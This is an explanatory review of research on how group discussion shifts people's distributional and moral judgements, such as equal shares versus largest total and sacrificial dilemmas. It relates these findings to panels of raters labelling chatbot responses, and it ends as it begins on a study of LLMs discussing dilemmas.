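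This is a large difference, but discussion was only one of many possible causes. The researchers had interviewed the raters and looked for people who could explain their reasoning clearly. The raters also had weeks of practice and worked from definitions the researchers had already improved. In two pilot studies with crowdworkers, alpha for the qualities ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 with the first definitions and from 0.12 to 0.43 with better ones. Clearer wording may therefore account for part of the gain.

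The raters also had reasons to agree with one another. They received weekly feedback on their results. One group worked quickly and had good agreement scores, and the researchers raised its pay from $15 to $18 an hour. In the closing survey, a rater described how hard it was to get back to labels that were "consistent with the team as a whole". The raters were also politically similar, and none of those who answered the survey placed themselves in the centre or on the right. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge this narrow range of views and add that alpha measures how much raters agree, not how good their labels are.

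### Agreement can have different causes

Suppose the two raters who wanted to give Ana all ten hours switch to the equal split after a discussion. The discussion may have clarified the task by alerting them to the parent's request for equal shares, which they had overlooked. They may have heard an argument that changed their view of what is fair. Or they may still prefer the larger total but have given way to finish the job. In each case, the developer receives five votes for the equal split.

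These cases can produce the same agreement score. When five raters split three to two, four of the ten pairs agree. When all five choose the same answer, all ten pairs agree, and the score would be just as high if everyone had moved to the larger total instead. Schaekermann and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw where they disagreed moved closer together, sometimes because they were convinced and sometimes to appease others. A panel can also agree when nobody has a real preference. Five people could settle on a score for that reply to "Hello", but the developer would learn nothing about their values.

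Giving the raters similar cases to judge alone later would help show whether they had been convinced or had only given way. Those who had given way would probably return to the larger total, while those who had been convinced would keep choosing the equal split. The hired raters in the ten-week project labelled new comments alone between meetings, so their shared understanding evidently carried over to cases they hadn't discussed. But they were still due feedback the next week, so their labels don't show what they would have chosen without that pressure.

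Discussion that corrects raters' misreadings of a case is useful to nearly any developer, because a rating based on a misreading doesn't express a view about the case. Discussion that persuades raters to change their views suits a developer that wants the panel to decide, but not one that wants to know how a community is divided. When raters give way without being persuaded, the data look cleaner but are no more useful to any developer.

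### Should the data keep the disagreement?

In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement as an end in itself ("Selbstzweck" in German). They cite an analysis of two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which found that raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of these disagreements to pure error. Xu and colleagues want developers to publish each rater's choices instead of a single combined label. HelpSteer2's creators first released only average scores but later added the individual ratings.

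A reward model still has to rank outputs, because the parent who asks about tuition needs an answer and the chatbot can't split it 60/40 between two responses. But the developer can produce a ranking in more than one way, and some of these ways require the individual ratings.

Suppose 40% of raters care most about the total gain in marks and 60% care most about equal shares. They give each of three responses a score out of ten. The third response explains both ways of dividing the hours and asks what the families had agreed.

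| Response | Raters who favour the larger total (40%) | Raters who favour equal shares (60%) | Average score | Score from the less satisfied group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten hours to Ana | 9 | 2 | 4.8 | 2 |
| Five hours each | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Explain both and ask | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

The response "five hours each" has the highest average score. If the developer wants to avoid leaving any group badly dissatisfied, the best response is to explain both options and ask. Xu and colleagues mention a training method that optimises for the worst-served group. Both rules give a complete ranking, but a developer who kept only the averages, or only a panel's verdict, could not apply the worst-served-group rule.

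When a single decision is unavoidable, Xu and colleagues suggest copying the courts, which issue one binding judgement and publish the dissenting opinions with it. A panel could do the same by recording its verdict along with each member's vote and objections. This record would help people who later review the decision or revise the guidelines, even if the dissents were never used to train the chatbot.

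Ghafouri and colleagues raise the more serious objection that methods that preserve disagreement assume each label expresses a preference, and some labels don't. Keeping all three scores for the reply to "Hello" would treat noise as diversity. Xu and colleagues accept that errors are difficult to separate from genuine differences in practice. Repeating some cases would help, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5–8% of each rater's items should be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. A rater's disagreement with the majority is probably worth keeping if she prefers the larger total both times, but it is much weaker evidence of her values if she changes sides without having discussed the case.

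## Do discussing groups choose the largest total or the more equal share?

Discussion tends to make people care more about whoever would get least. After discussion, people seem to favour an equal split more when it is the best option for that person, but they often move away from it when another option would leave that person better off. Little evidence suggests that discussion makes people without a stake favour the largest total regardless of who gets it.

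### Ten minutes of chat

Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026), in *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*, brought 240 people, nine in ten of them students, to a laboratory in Lyon and put them in groups of five. Each person received a position from A to E at random and kept it throughout. Members then privately ranked seven ways of sharing money within their group (amounts in euros):

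| Member | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 | Option 6 | Option 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.5 | 24 | 21.5 | 19 | 16 | 14 | 11 |
| B | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13.5 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| C | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| E | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 8 | 9.5 | 11 |
| Total | 60 | 59 | 58 | 57.5 | 57 | 56.5 | 55 |

As the split becomes more equal, A and B lose money, D and E gain, and C always gets €11. The researchers might later pick one member at random and pay the whole group according to that person's ranking, with a 38% chance of using the first choice, 24% for the second and none for the last.

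After the first ranking, 175 people chatted by text with their group for ten minutes. The other 65 spent the ten minutes alone, writing about the arguments for and against the options, and also learned how many members of their group had put each option first. Everyone then ranked the options again in private. The researchers then moved people into new groups, in the same positions, and asked for a third ranking without further discussion.

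Before the chat, 40% of people ranked the most unequal option first and 46% ranked the equal split first. Afterwards, the figures were 20% and 65%. When people decided for a new group they hadn't talked to, the figures were 32% and 55%, so more than half of the change disappeared. People ranked the options in much the same way when a group vote would decide the outcome.

The researchers' main measure uses the whole ranking. Seven options make 21 pairs, and the score is the share of those pairs in which a person ranks the more equal option higher. Someone who ranks the options from most to least equal scores 1, and someone who does the reverse scores 0. A person who puts the equal split first but ranks the other six from most to least unequal scores 6/21, or 0.29. (The notes under two of the paper's tables reverse this scale, but the definition and the results both make clear that 1 is the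 most egalitarian score.)

| Members | First ranking | After ten minutes | In a new group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: A and B (70 people) | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Chat: C (35 people) | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Chat: D and E (70 people) | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Chat: everyone | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Writing: A and B (26 people) | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Writing: C (13 people) | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Writing: D and E (26 people) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
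| Writing: everyone | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The average score rose by 0.19 after the chat and by 0.05 after writing, and the difference is statistically significant. But about two thirds of the rise after the chat came from A and B, who were giving up their own money. Raters don't lose money by choosing a fairer answer, so the average rise is weaker evidence about them than it seems.

### What changed people's minds?

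Ferreira and colleagues consider three explanations. People may hear a convincing argument (persuasion). They may see what others prefer and want to look just as fair, to themselves as well as to others (social comparison). Or they may become attached to the people they are talking to and want them to do well (group identity).

The third ranking helps to separate these. A good argument should still seem good in a new group, but attachment to the old group shouldn't affect a decision about strangers. The researchers therefore treat the fall in the chatters' average score between the second and third rankings as the effect of group identity. They treat the writers' change as the effect of social comparison, because the writers had seen their group's choices but had never talked. Persuasion is whatever remains. Using 0.565, the average of the writers' two later scores:

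Group identity = 0.71 − 0.62 = 0.09

Social comparison = 0.565 − 0.52 = 0.045

Persuasion = 0.62 − 0.565 = 0.055

On this account, group identity explains about half of the overall change and about three quarters of the change among A and B. The effects of persuasion and social comparison are statistically significant only when added together.

The method assumes that people persuaded in one group stay persuaded when they move to another. Perhaps A accepted that the equal split was fair but needed to hear the argument again from people who would benefit from that split. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that this would make group identity look more important than it was. The figure for social comparison also includes the effect of thinking about the options for ten minutes, since the writers did both.

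The chats suggest that arguments influenced people's choices. Three assistants sorted the messages into categories and found an average of 5.5 different arguments about equality or fairness per group, compared with 0.5 about efficiency. People moved less towards equality in groups that raised more efficiency arguments. This is only a correlation, and people who were already coming to prefer the equal split may have thought of more reasons for it. But people were not just following the majority, because groups moved towards equality whatever their middle member initially preferred.

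The options also made equality easy to defend. Moving from the most unequal option to the equal split costs A and B a combined €20.50 and gives D and E a combined €15.50, so the group loses only €5 out of €60. A couldn't claim to have earned the extra money, because positions were assigned at random. In the tuition example, dividing the hours equally reduces the total gain by a third, compared with a twelfth in Lyon, so a panel would have a much stronger argument for the larger total.

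### The members with nothing to gain

The people in position C are most like raters, because the choice never affected their own pay. Their average score rose from 0.69 to 0.87 after the chat and was still 0.85 in the new groups, so they apparently weren't just being kind to the people they had met. For a developer, this is more encouraging than the result for A and B, whose scores fell most of the way back to where they started.

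But the C members who wrote alone also moved towards equality, from 0.56 to 0.71, a rise of 0.15 compared with 0.18 after the chat. So people without a stake may become more egalitarian when they think about a division for ten minutes, whether or not they discuss it.

Ferreira and colleagues nevertheless estimate that persuasion raised the C members' scores by 0.125, more than half of their total change, although this isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimate appears to depend on treating both groups as if they had the same starting score. Measuring every change from about 0.655, the average of all 48 starting scores, reproduces the published figures. When each group is measured from its own starting point, the writers had gained slightly more than the chatters by the third ranking (0.18 compared with 0.16).

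The chat may still have had an effect of its own. Someone who starts at 0.69 has less room to rise than someone who starts at 0.56, and 13 writers are too few for a reliable comparison. The writers also knew how their group had voted, which a rater working alone normally wouldn't. And the C members who chatted talked to four people who did have money at stake, while everyone on a panel of raters would be disinterested.

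### Dividing money among strangers

In *Social deliberation systematically shifts resource allocation decisions* (Ueshima, Mercier and Kameda, 2021), 322 participants divided money among other people and received none themselves, which put them closer to the position of a rater. The researchers also separated the aim of making shares equal from the aim of making the smallest share as large as possible, which economists and philosophers call "maximin". The Lyon experiment could not distinguish between these two aims.

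In one problem, the option with the largest total gave the three recipients 200, 1,350 and 1,950 yen. The other two rows in the table are invented, to show how the most equal option can differ from the one that is best for the poorest person.

| Option | Smallest share | Middle share | Largest share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 200 | 1,350 | 1,950 | 3,500 |
| Most equal | 500 | 550 | 600 | 1,650 |
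| Best for the poorest | 600 | 900 | 1,500 | 3,000 |

In this example, the most equal option would leave all three people worse off than the option that is best for the poorest. Someone might still prefer it because they think large gaps are bad in themselves. But someone who chose it to protect the poorest person would have made a mistake, which a partner could point out.

*Deliberation Enhances Endorsements of the “Maximin” Allocation* (Ueshima and Kameda, 2019), a conference poster about the same research, describes the procedure. Students at Hokkaido University in Japan first solved 40 such problems alone. Some then worked in pairs and had to agree on answers to 5 of the problems (in the first study) or 12 (in the second), while others answered the same number of problems again alone. Finally, everyone repeated all 40 problems alone.

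In both studies, people who had talked in pairs switched from the most equal option to the one best for the poorest, while people who had worked alone did not. Those who had talked also changed their choices on problems they had not discussed, so they were not simply remembering what they had agreed. Five months later, some participants from the second study answered the 40 problems again online. Those who had discussed the choices still favoured the poorest more often than they had at the start.

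This is probably the best evidence that discussion can have a lasting effect on how disinterested people divide things. The people in the comparison group, who worked alone, made the choices again but did not have to justify them to anyone. The experiment therefore rules out practice as the explanation, but not the possibility that having to explain a choice would have been enough to produce the effect without a partner's reply.

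Ueshima and colleagues also analysed about 7,500 remarks from the conversations. They concluded that some people had chosen equality as a shortcut when they really cared about the poorest recipient. In one conversation quoted on the poster, a participant explained that they had tried to minimise the spread between the shares, except when the smallest share fell below 200 yen, because they felt sorry for whoever would get it. Their partner had been looking at the smallest share from the start.

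How often a pair mentioned the smallest share did not predict whether they would change their choices. In the second study, however, pairs who more often mentioned the smallest share and the spread one after the other were more likely to change. This fits the idea that people needed to compare the two aims before they could see the difference, although people who already had doubts may have been more likely to make the comparison.

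In *Reducing variance or helping the worst-off?*, a short summary of this research, Kameda argues that people are concerned about the worst-off almost from the start. They attend to the worst-off position within about half a second of seeing a problem, even if they go on to choose the largest total. Discussion would then strengthen a concern people already had, which may be why a short conversation could have such a lasting effect.

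These results can be reconciled with the Lyon experiment. In Lyon, every step towards equality also raised the smallest share, from €1.50 in the first option to €11 in the last. A person who cared only about E would therefore have ranked the seven options in the same order as someone who cared only about equality, and both would have scored 1. Some of the apparent growth in preference for equality may have been concern for the person with the smallest share.

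This difference could easily affect how raters compare chatbot answers. Suppose one answer to the tuition question recommends dividing the hours so that Ana and Ben each gain 7.5 marks, and another recommends a group course that would add 12 marks for Ana and 8 for Ben. If the Japanese results carry over, a panel that discussed the two answers would be more likely to choose the course than the same raters working alone, because even Ben gains more from it. A developer who had read only the Lyon results would expect discussion to make the panel less likely to choose it.

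### Choosing a rule before knowing who benefits

Raters could also discuss general rules instead of individual cases, as they would if a developer asked them to help write the guidelines. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports similar experiments, in which groups had to choose a principle for distributing income before any member knew how much they would earn.

The idea comes from a disagreement between the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. Harsanyi argued that self-interested people who did not know their own position would choose whatever maximised the group's total utility, or wellbeing. Rawls imagined a similar choice but concluded that they would make the worst-off person as well off as possible. Frohlich and Oppenheimer suspected that neither man could work out the answer alone, because one person can't reliably imagine the give and take through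 which a group reaches agreement. They therefore asked groups to make the choice.

The groups generally reached agreement, and by far the most popular choice was a third principle, which was to maximise average income as long as nobody fell below a minimum. Suppose one policy produces an average income of £30,000 and a lowest income of £8,000, a second produces £27,000 and £14,000, and a third produces £20,000 and £16,000. If income is a fair measure of wellbeing, Harsanyi's principle selects the first policy and Rawls's selects the third. A group that sets the minimum at £12,000 would choose the second.

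This compromise limits what efficiency can justify, but how much depends on where the group sets the minimum. At £15,000, only Rawls's choice would qualify, and at £5,000 the minimum would make no difference. A panel writing such a rule for a chatbot would have to specify the figure, or at least explain how to find it.

It is also unclear how much the discussion contributed. In a later version of the experiment with 470 people, 58% had already preferred the principle their group went on to choose, so a simple vote might often have produced the same result.

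These people's impartiality also differed somewhat from that of raters. Each of them might have ended up with the lowest income, so a guaranteed minimum insured them against that risk. Raters who will never live under the rule don't need that insurance. They might set a lower minimum because they have nothing to fear, or a higher one because they won't have to pay for it.

### When discussion favours the larger total

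Groups do sometimes move towards the largest total, particularly when some members have information that the others need. *Discussion and fairness in a laboratory voting experiment* explains that democratic theorists often expect communication before a vote to make the outcome fairer, but that people can also use it strategically. A voting game with 468 players at Hamburg University showed both effects.

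Groups of three "white" and three "blue" players voted on three policies. In good economic conditions, policy A gave everyone 20 points, so the most efficient policy was also equal. In bad conditions, policy B was the most efficient, giving each white player 20 points and each blue player 10. Policy C would have given the blues more but left the whites with nothing. Only the whites received hints about the conditions, and each hint was right 70% of the time.

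When nobody could communicate, most blues voted for C. Both colours supported the efficient policy more often when the whites could send messages, and the blues supported it most often when they could send messages too. Some blues voted for B, accepting half as many points as the whites. Here, discussion moved people towards a larger total, shared less equally.

The effect weakened over 20 rounds, as the whites lied more and the blues became less willing to cooperate. In bad conditions, C soon became the blues' most common choice again. How often the whites lied also depended on who could talk to whom. When their hints pointed to bad conditions, the whites misreported the hints 11% of the time if only the whites could send messages and everyone saw every message. They did so 22% of the time if the blues could write too, and 35% of the time if the whites could first confer in private.

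Raters who compare two chatbot answers have no comparable reason to deceive one another, so the decline may not occur among them. But they may well have different information. If one panel member is a teacher who can explain why extra lessons would help Ana much more than Ben, the others may move towards the larger total even if their values stay the same, because they now understand how much an equal split would reduce that total.

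### Why does thinking alone seem to favour efficiency?

In *Deliberation favours social efficiency by making people disregard their relative shares* (Capraro, Corgnet and colleagues, 2017), which appears to contradict the Lyon result, "deliberation" means individual reflection rather than group discussion.

Participants in the United States and India made six decisions about how much real money they and one anonymous person would receive. The researchers sorted them by what their choices had in common: the largest total, equal payoffs, the most money for themselves, or the biggest lead over the other person, which the paper calls spite. Among 316 of the participants, some had to answer within five seconds and others had to wait at least 15.

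People who had to wait favoured the largest total more often. They were also less egalitarian and less spiteful, each on one of the paper's two measures, with no significant difference on the other. Capraro and colleagues also gave a separate group of 192 people, who had no time limits, a test whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. (For example, if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.) Those who scored higher were more likely to favour the largest total and less likely to be egalitarian or spiteful.

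The C members who wrote alone in Lyon also reflected, but they became more egalitarian. One likely reason is that choosing equality had different effects in the two experiments. Suppose you can choose between $10 each, or $10 for yourself and $16 for a stranger. A person deciding in a hurry might reject the second option because the stranger would get more. After a few more seconds, they may realise that the equal option costs the stranger $6 and benefits nobody. In Lyon, by contrast, the equal split gave the poorest member €9.50 more than the most unequal option did.

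Capraro and colleagues argue that reflection helps people set aside their concern about how their own share compares with someone else's. Raters have no share of their own, so this mechanism would have little effect on their judgements. The researchers also found no relationship between reflection and concern for the person with the lowest payoff. This is compatible with the Japanese finding that talking to someone increased that concern and working alone did not.

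The amount of reflection differs too. Capraro and colleagues compared a rushed answer with one that took at least 15 seconds. A rater who reads two long responses already takes longer than that, so we need to know what happens when raters spend ten minutes instead of a few. The Lyon writers are better evidence of this, although few of them were in position C. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* describes the role of intuition in these trade-offs as largely neglected, so it would be unwise to base a general rule on the timed experiments. Research on sacrificial dilemmas links reflection with accepting one death to save five people, but it does not show how people would divide money or tuition.

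### Who earned what, and who is in the room

A group's choice also depends on how the inequality arose. In *Meeting Needs*, Pritzlaff-Scheele and Zauchner (2017) split 365 participants into groups of five and gave each group 20 tokens to divide. The members already held 9, 14, 17, 23 and 37 tokens, assigned either by lottery or by performance in a test.

The 20 tokens could be divided equally, which would give each person four and leave the gaps unchanged, or they could all go to the three poorest members, which would bring those three up to 20 each. Of the procedures the researchers put to the groups, the most widely accepted was "weaker first", which gives priority to those with least. After a written discussion, more people accepted it and fewer accepted the alternatives. Like the students in Hokkaido, these groups put helping the worst-off ahead of dividing the money equally, although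 many members argued for a mixture of need and equality.

Acceptance of "weaker first" was lower when the tokens came out of the members' own holdings, and lower still when those holdings reflected performance in the test. The Lyon experiment excluded such considerations by assigning positions at random. Ferreira and colleagues give this as a reason for caution about real-world decisions. Requests to a chatbot often include information about who worked, who paid or who is to blame. If the parent mentions that Ben's family paid most of the cost, a panel might spend much of its time discussing proportional equity, which none of the seven Lyon options represented.

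In *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation, in groups whose members held either similar or mixed views. The paper concluded that discussion did not significantly change individual preferences. Unlike A and B in Lyon, the participants were not talking to the people who would lose out if they kept the money. That may help explain why the results differed, since so much of the change in Lyon depended on who was in the group. An ordinary panel of raters would resemble the refugee experiment in this respect, because Ana and Ben would not be taking part.

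## Do groups accept harm for the greater good more readily than individuals?

Groups accepted harm for the greater good slightly more readily than individuals in several experiments, and less readily in others. The direction seems to depend partly on what members thought before they talked, and perhaps on whether they were judging someone else's choice or making their own.

Raters sometimes have to judge whether harm is acceptable for the greater good. For example, a user might ask a chatbot whether a charity worker may lie to donors to raise more money for people in need. One response says the lie is acceptable because it would help so many people, and the other says deceiving donors is wrong whatever the money would achieve. Unlike in the example of dividing tuition hours, the option with the larger total benefit also wrongs someone.

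### What a sacrificial dilemma measures

Psychologists usually study such choices with sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a track where it would kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man into its path. Researchers call accepting the one death "utilitarian", after the theory that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone. They call refusing "deontological", after theories in which some duties, such as not killing, hold even when breaking them would do more good.

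Accepting the death is only a rough measure of whether someone favours efficiency. Pulling the lever produces the largest total, with five survivors instead of one, but it requires causing a death, whereas giving Ana all ten hours of tuition only leaves Ben without help. A person could easily choose the largest total for the tuition and still refuse to push the man.

People can also give the same answer for different reasons. Keshmirian's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups*, reviews research in which people with psychopathic traits gave more utilitarian answers, probably because moral rules mattered less to them rather than because they cared more about the greater good. Refusing the utilitarian option is also ambiguous. In most of these dilemmas that option requires acting, so people may refuse because they dislike intervening rather than because they have firm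 principles.

### A small shift in Munich

The best-known study of groups is *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022), and the thesis includes its full manuscript. In the first experiment, 73 people met in Munich in 16 groups of four or five. Each person read 16 stories in which someone helped a larger number of people by breaking a moral rule. Half were standard sacrificial dilemmas, and the researchers wrote the other half to be closer to ordinary life. For example, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany, but keeps quiet to protect a trade deal that will create 10,000 jobs.

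Participants first rated privately how acceptable each choice was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). Their groups then discussed eight of the stories and had three minutes to agree on a rating for each. Finally, everyone rated all 16 stories alone again.

Before the discussion, private ratings of the stories that groups would discuss averaged 3.99, almost exactly the neutral midpoint. Group verdicts averaged 4.25, about a quarter of a point higher. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.45 times as high for a group verdict as for a private rating. For example, if half of the private ratings were above a given point, about 59% of the group verdicts would be. The difference is statistically clear, but it would change the outcome in only a minority of cases.

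When people rated the stories again on their own, their ratings returned to their original levels. Ratings of the stories they hadn't discussed didn't change, so rereading a story had little effect by itself.

The second experiment took place online, with 70 people in 15 groups and eight of the original stories. The average rating rose from 3.87 before discussion to 4.11 in the groups, then fell to 4.01 when people judged alone again, so more than half of the increase remained. Only the difference between the first private ratings and the group ratings was statistically significant. The finding that people return to their original views when they judge alone again is therefore well supported for the face-to-face groups but much less certain for the online ones.

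*“Me” versus “We” in moral dilemmas* (Curseu, Fodor and colleagues, 2020) found a similar shift when 221 people decided on ten dilemmas alone and then in small groups. The groups' decisions were more utilitarian than their average member's but less utilitarian than their most utilitarian member's. The same was true in Munich, where the ratings of each group's most utilitarian member averaged 4.76. These groups reached compromises slightly more utilitarian than their members' average, and did not adopt positions more extreme than any member's own.

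The make-up of the group also mattered. Groups whose members began with more utilitarian views reached more utilitarian decisions, and groups with more fragmented views reached less utilitarian ones. Of the two kinds of minority influence that Curseu and colleagues distinguish, "cognitive dissent" was associated with more utilitarian decisions and "normative deviance" with less utilitarian ones. Two panels of raters could therefore disagree about the charity worker's lie because their members differed, even if discussion affected both panels in the same way.

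### Did company make the harm less stressful?

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami considered three ways discussion might change a verdict. People might defend the moral rule in front of others to look trustworthy, which would make groups less utilitarian. They might reason better together, which would make groups more utilitarian and also change what members thought afterwards. Or being in a group might make it less distressing to approve of breaking a rule, which would make groups more utilitarian only while they were together.

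The results of the first experiment fitted the stress explanation best, but the researchers had not registered it as a hypothesis in advance. They therefore tested it in the second experiment by measuring participants' anxiety after each stage. Anxiety was lower after the group stage than after the first private stage.

Anxiety was lower still after the final private stage, but the ratings from that stage weren't the most utilitarian, as they should have been if feeling calmer makes people accept harm. Anxiety may have fallen because the stories became familiar. The experiment can't rule that out, because no comparison group went through the same stages without talking. Keshmirian suggests that the calming effect of the discussion carried over into the last stage, but doesn't explain why it no longer affected people's judgements.

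The researchers also checked whether people wanted to appear competent or felt socially connected to their group. Neither was significantly related to the verdicts, but a comparison across 15 groups could easily miss a real relationship.

### Consequences, rules and reluctance to act

A later study, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (Rokosz, Białek and colleagues, 2025), examined which part of people's moral judgement changes in a group. It used a computational model to separate three possibilities that the standard dilemmas mix together.

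The approach comes from *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017), which presents a model that estimates three quantities. Sensitivity to consequences (C) is how much people's answers depend on whether acting would do more good than harm. Sensitivity to norms (N) is how much their answers depend on whether a moral rule forbids or requires the action. General preference for inaction (I) is how much people prefer to do nothing, regardless of the consequences and the rules.

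A standard dilemma can't separate these, because it always combines a forbidden action with a good overall outcome. The model therefore also needs cases where the forbidden action would do more harm than good, and others where a rule requires people to act.

The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, a person follows the consequences. If not, they follow the rule with probability N. If neither settles the matter, they do nothing with probability I. For a forbidden action that would do more good than harm, this gives:

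P(accepting the action) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Suppose that for people judging alone C is 0.2 and both N and I are 0.5. They accept the action in 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4, or 40%, of cases. If groups accept it in 50% of cases, any of three changes could be responsible, as these invented figures show:

| Who is judging | Forbidden action that does more good | Forbidden action that does more harm | Required action that does more good |
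|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Groups more sensitive to consequences (C = 0.33) | 50% | 17% | 83% |
| Groups less sensitive to norms (N = 0.25) | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Groups less reluctant to act (I = 0.25) | 50% | 30% | 90% |

All three kinds of group look identical in the standard dilemma, shown in the first column of percentages, but they differ in the other columns. When breaking a rule would do more harm than good, groups that care more about consequences become less willing to break it, while the other two kinds become more willing.

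Rokosz and colleagues found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but found no difference in sensitivity to norms or reluctance to act. This counts against the stress explanation, because people who felt less distress about breaking a rule should also have given the rule less weight. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a real difference can go undetected, and the estimates depend on participants agreeing with the researchers about what the rule is and which option does more good.

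If the finding holds for raters, a panel would be more likely than individuals to accept the charity worker's lie when it would help very many people, but no more tolerant of lies that do little good. That would be more reassuring than if panels cared less about dishonesty in general.

Individual reflection seems to work differently. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reports on experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski in which asking people to think about the reasons for their choices made them more sensitive to moral rules. The researchers did not control which reasons people thought about, but the result makes it less likely that groups accept harm just because their members have spent longer thinking about the case.

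### When groups became less willing

Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, found the opposite pattern among 119 female students in Japan. The students answered the trolley dilemma within five seconds, again with no time limit, and again after discussing it for about five minutes in groups of three or four. The proportion who would pull the lever fell from 52.9% to 43.7% and then to 37.0%.

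These percentages correspond to 63, 52 and 44 students, so more than half of the drop happened before any discussion. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the last drop could be due to discussion, being asked a third time, or having longer to think. The researchers acknowledge that repeating the question may have affected the answers. They also asked only for each student's own view after the discussion, not for a group verdict, so the study isn't a direct test of the Munich result.

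The students also rated their agreement with statements such as "I do not want to be responsible for victimizing one person." Agreement with such statements rose after the discussion, and students who agreed more strongly were less likely to pull the lever. Agreement with statements about human dignity and rights predicted their choices less consistently. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that many of the students who refused were avoiding responsibility, and that "deontological" may be the wrong word for their answers.

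In *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited 84 adolescents and 99 young adults in China, in groups of three who already knew one another. Each person decided alone what to do in the trolley and footbridge dilemmas, and the group then had to reach a unanimous decision. The last column of the table gives the calculated proportion of groups that would act if every group adopted the view of its majority. If a proportion p of individuals would act, the expected proportion of groups is p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

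| | Would act, deciding alone | Would act, deciding as a group | Expected from majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents, trolley | 77.4% | 84.6% | 87% |
| Adolescents, footbridge | 54.8% | 60.7% | 57% |
| Adults, trolley | 45.5% | 35.5% | 43% |
| Adults, footbridge | 24.2% | 3.0% | 15% |

The adolescents' decisions did not change significantly and are close to what majority rule would produce. The adults became less willing to act. Their fall in the trolley dilemma could be due to chance (p = 0.073), but in the footbridge dilemma only one of the 33 adult groups agreed to push the man, whereas majority rule would have produced about five. The calculation assumes that people's group membership was unrelated to their views. If friends tended to agree from the start, majority rule would have left the adults' figure closer to 24%, so it would explain the fall even less well.

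Adult groups that refused to act most often argued that the five people on the track were responsible for their own danger. Another common reason was legal trouble for whoever acted. Principles such as not harming others, or everyone's equal right to life, made up less than a fifth of the reasons in either dilemma. As in Japan, refusing to act often had little to do with a moral rule.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those in Munich because the Munich participants judged what somebody else had done, while the Chinese participants had to say what they would do themselves. People imagining their own decision may think more about blame and punishment. Raters are usually closer to the Munich participants, since they judge an answer a chatbot has given. But a panel that felt responsible for what the chatbot will tell thousands of users might behave more like the Chinese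 participants.

### Which explanations survive?

Reduced stress doesn't explain the results well. Apart from the problem of timing, it can't account for Chinese adults becoming so much less willing to push the man after talking to friends. Shared responsibility doesn't explain the results well either. If people accept harm more easily because the blame will be divided, deciding as a group should have made the Chinese adults more willing to push him, and the Japanese students should not have become more anxious to avoid responsibility.

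In *Compromising on Moral Issues*, Germar offers another explanation for the shift seen in Munich. In two preregistered studies, people judged ten dilemmas alone, then in groups, then alone again. They rated how acceptable and how morally required the utilitarian and deontological options were. The studies found evidence against a utilitarian shift. Groups instead settled on the least that everyone could agree to, so they rated both options as more acceptable and less strongly required.

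The Munich participants rated only the utilitarian choice, so their ratings could not show whether groups had also become more tolerant of the alternative. This matters because raters normally choose between two responses. If a panel finds both answers about the charity worker more acceptable than its members did alone, the preference between them may not change. But greater tolerance can't be the whole explanation, because it should have produced a greater willingness to act in general in the modelling study, and it didn't.

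Members' initial views are still a good predictor of the group's verdict. In Munich, groups whose members had initially given higher ratings also reached higher verdicts, and Germar found that verdicts moved towards the majority's opinion. Majority influence would also explain the Chinese adolescents' results. But it can't explain why the Munich verdicts rose from a neutral starting point, or why Curseu and colleagues found no significant effect of majority influence.

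Where groups did become more utilitarian, the best-supported explanation is that they paid more attention to consequences. This might also fit the results from China if discussion draws attention to every kind of consequence, including the risk of prosecution for whoever pushes the man. People judging a stranger's choice face no such risk themselves, so they would discuss only the lives or jobs at stake. Nobody has tested this, and it uses "consequences" more broadly than the model, which counts only the overall good and harm in the story.

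### Panels of AI models

Developers who use AI models in place of human raters could have several models discuss a case. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested how such discussion affects the moral judgements of large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots. The study used six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3. Each model rated dilemmas alone, and copies of the same model also discussed them in pairs or threes for up to six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgement.

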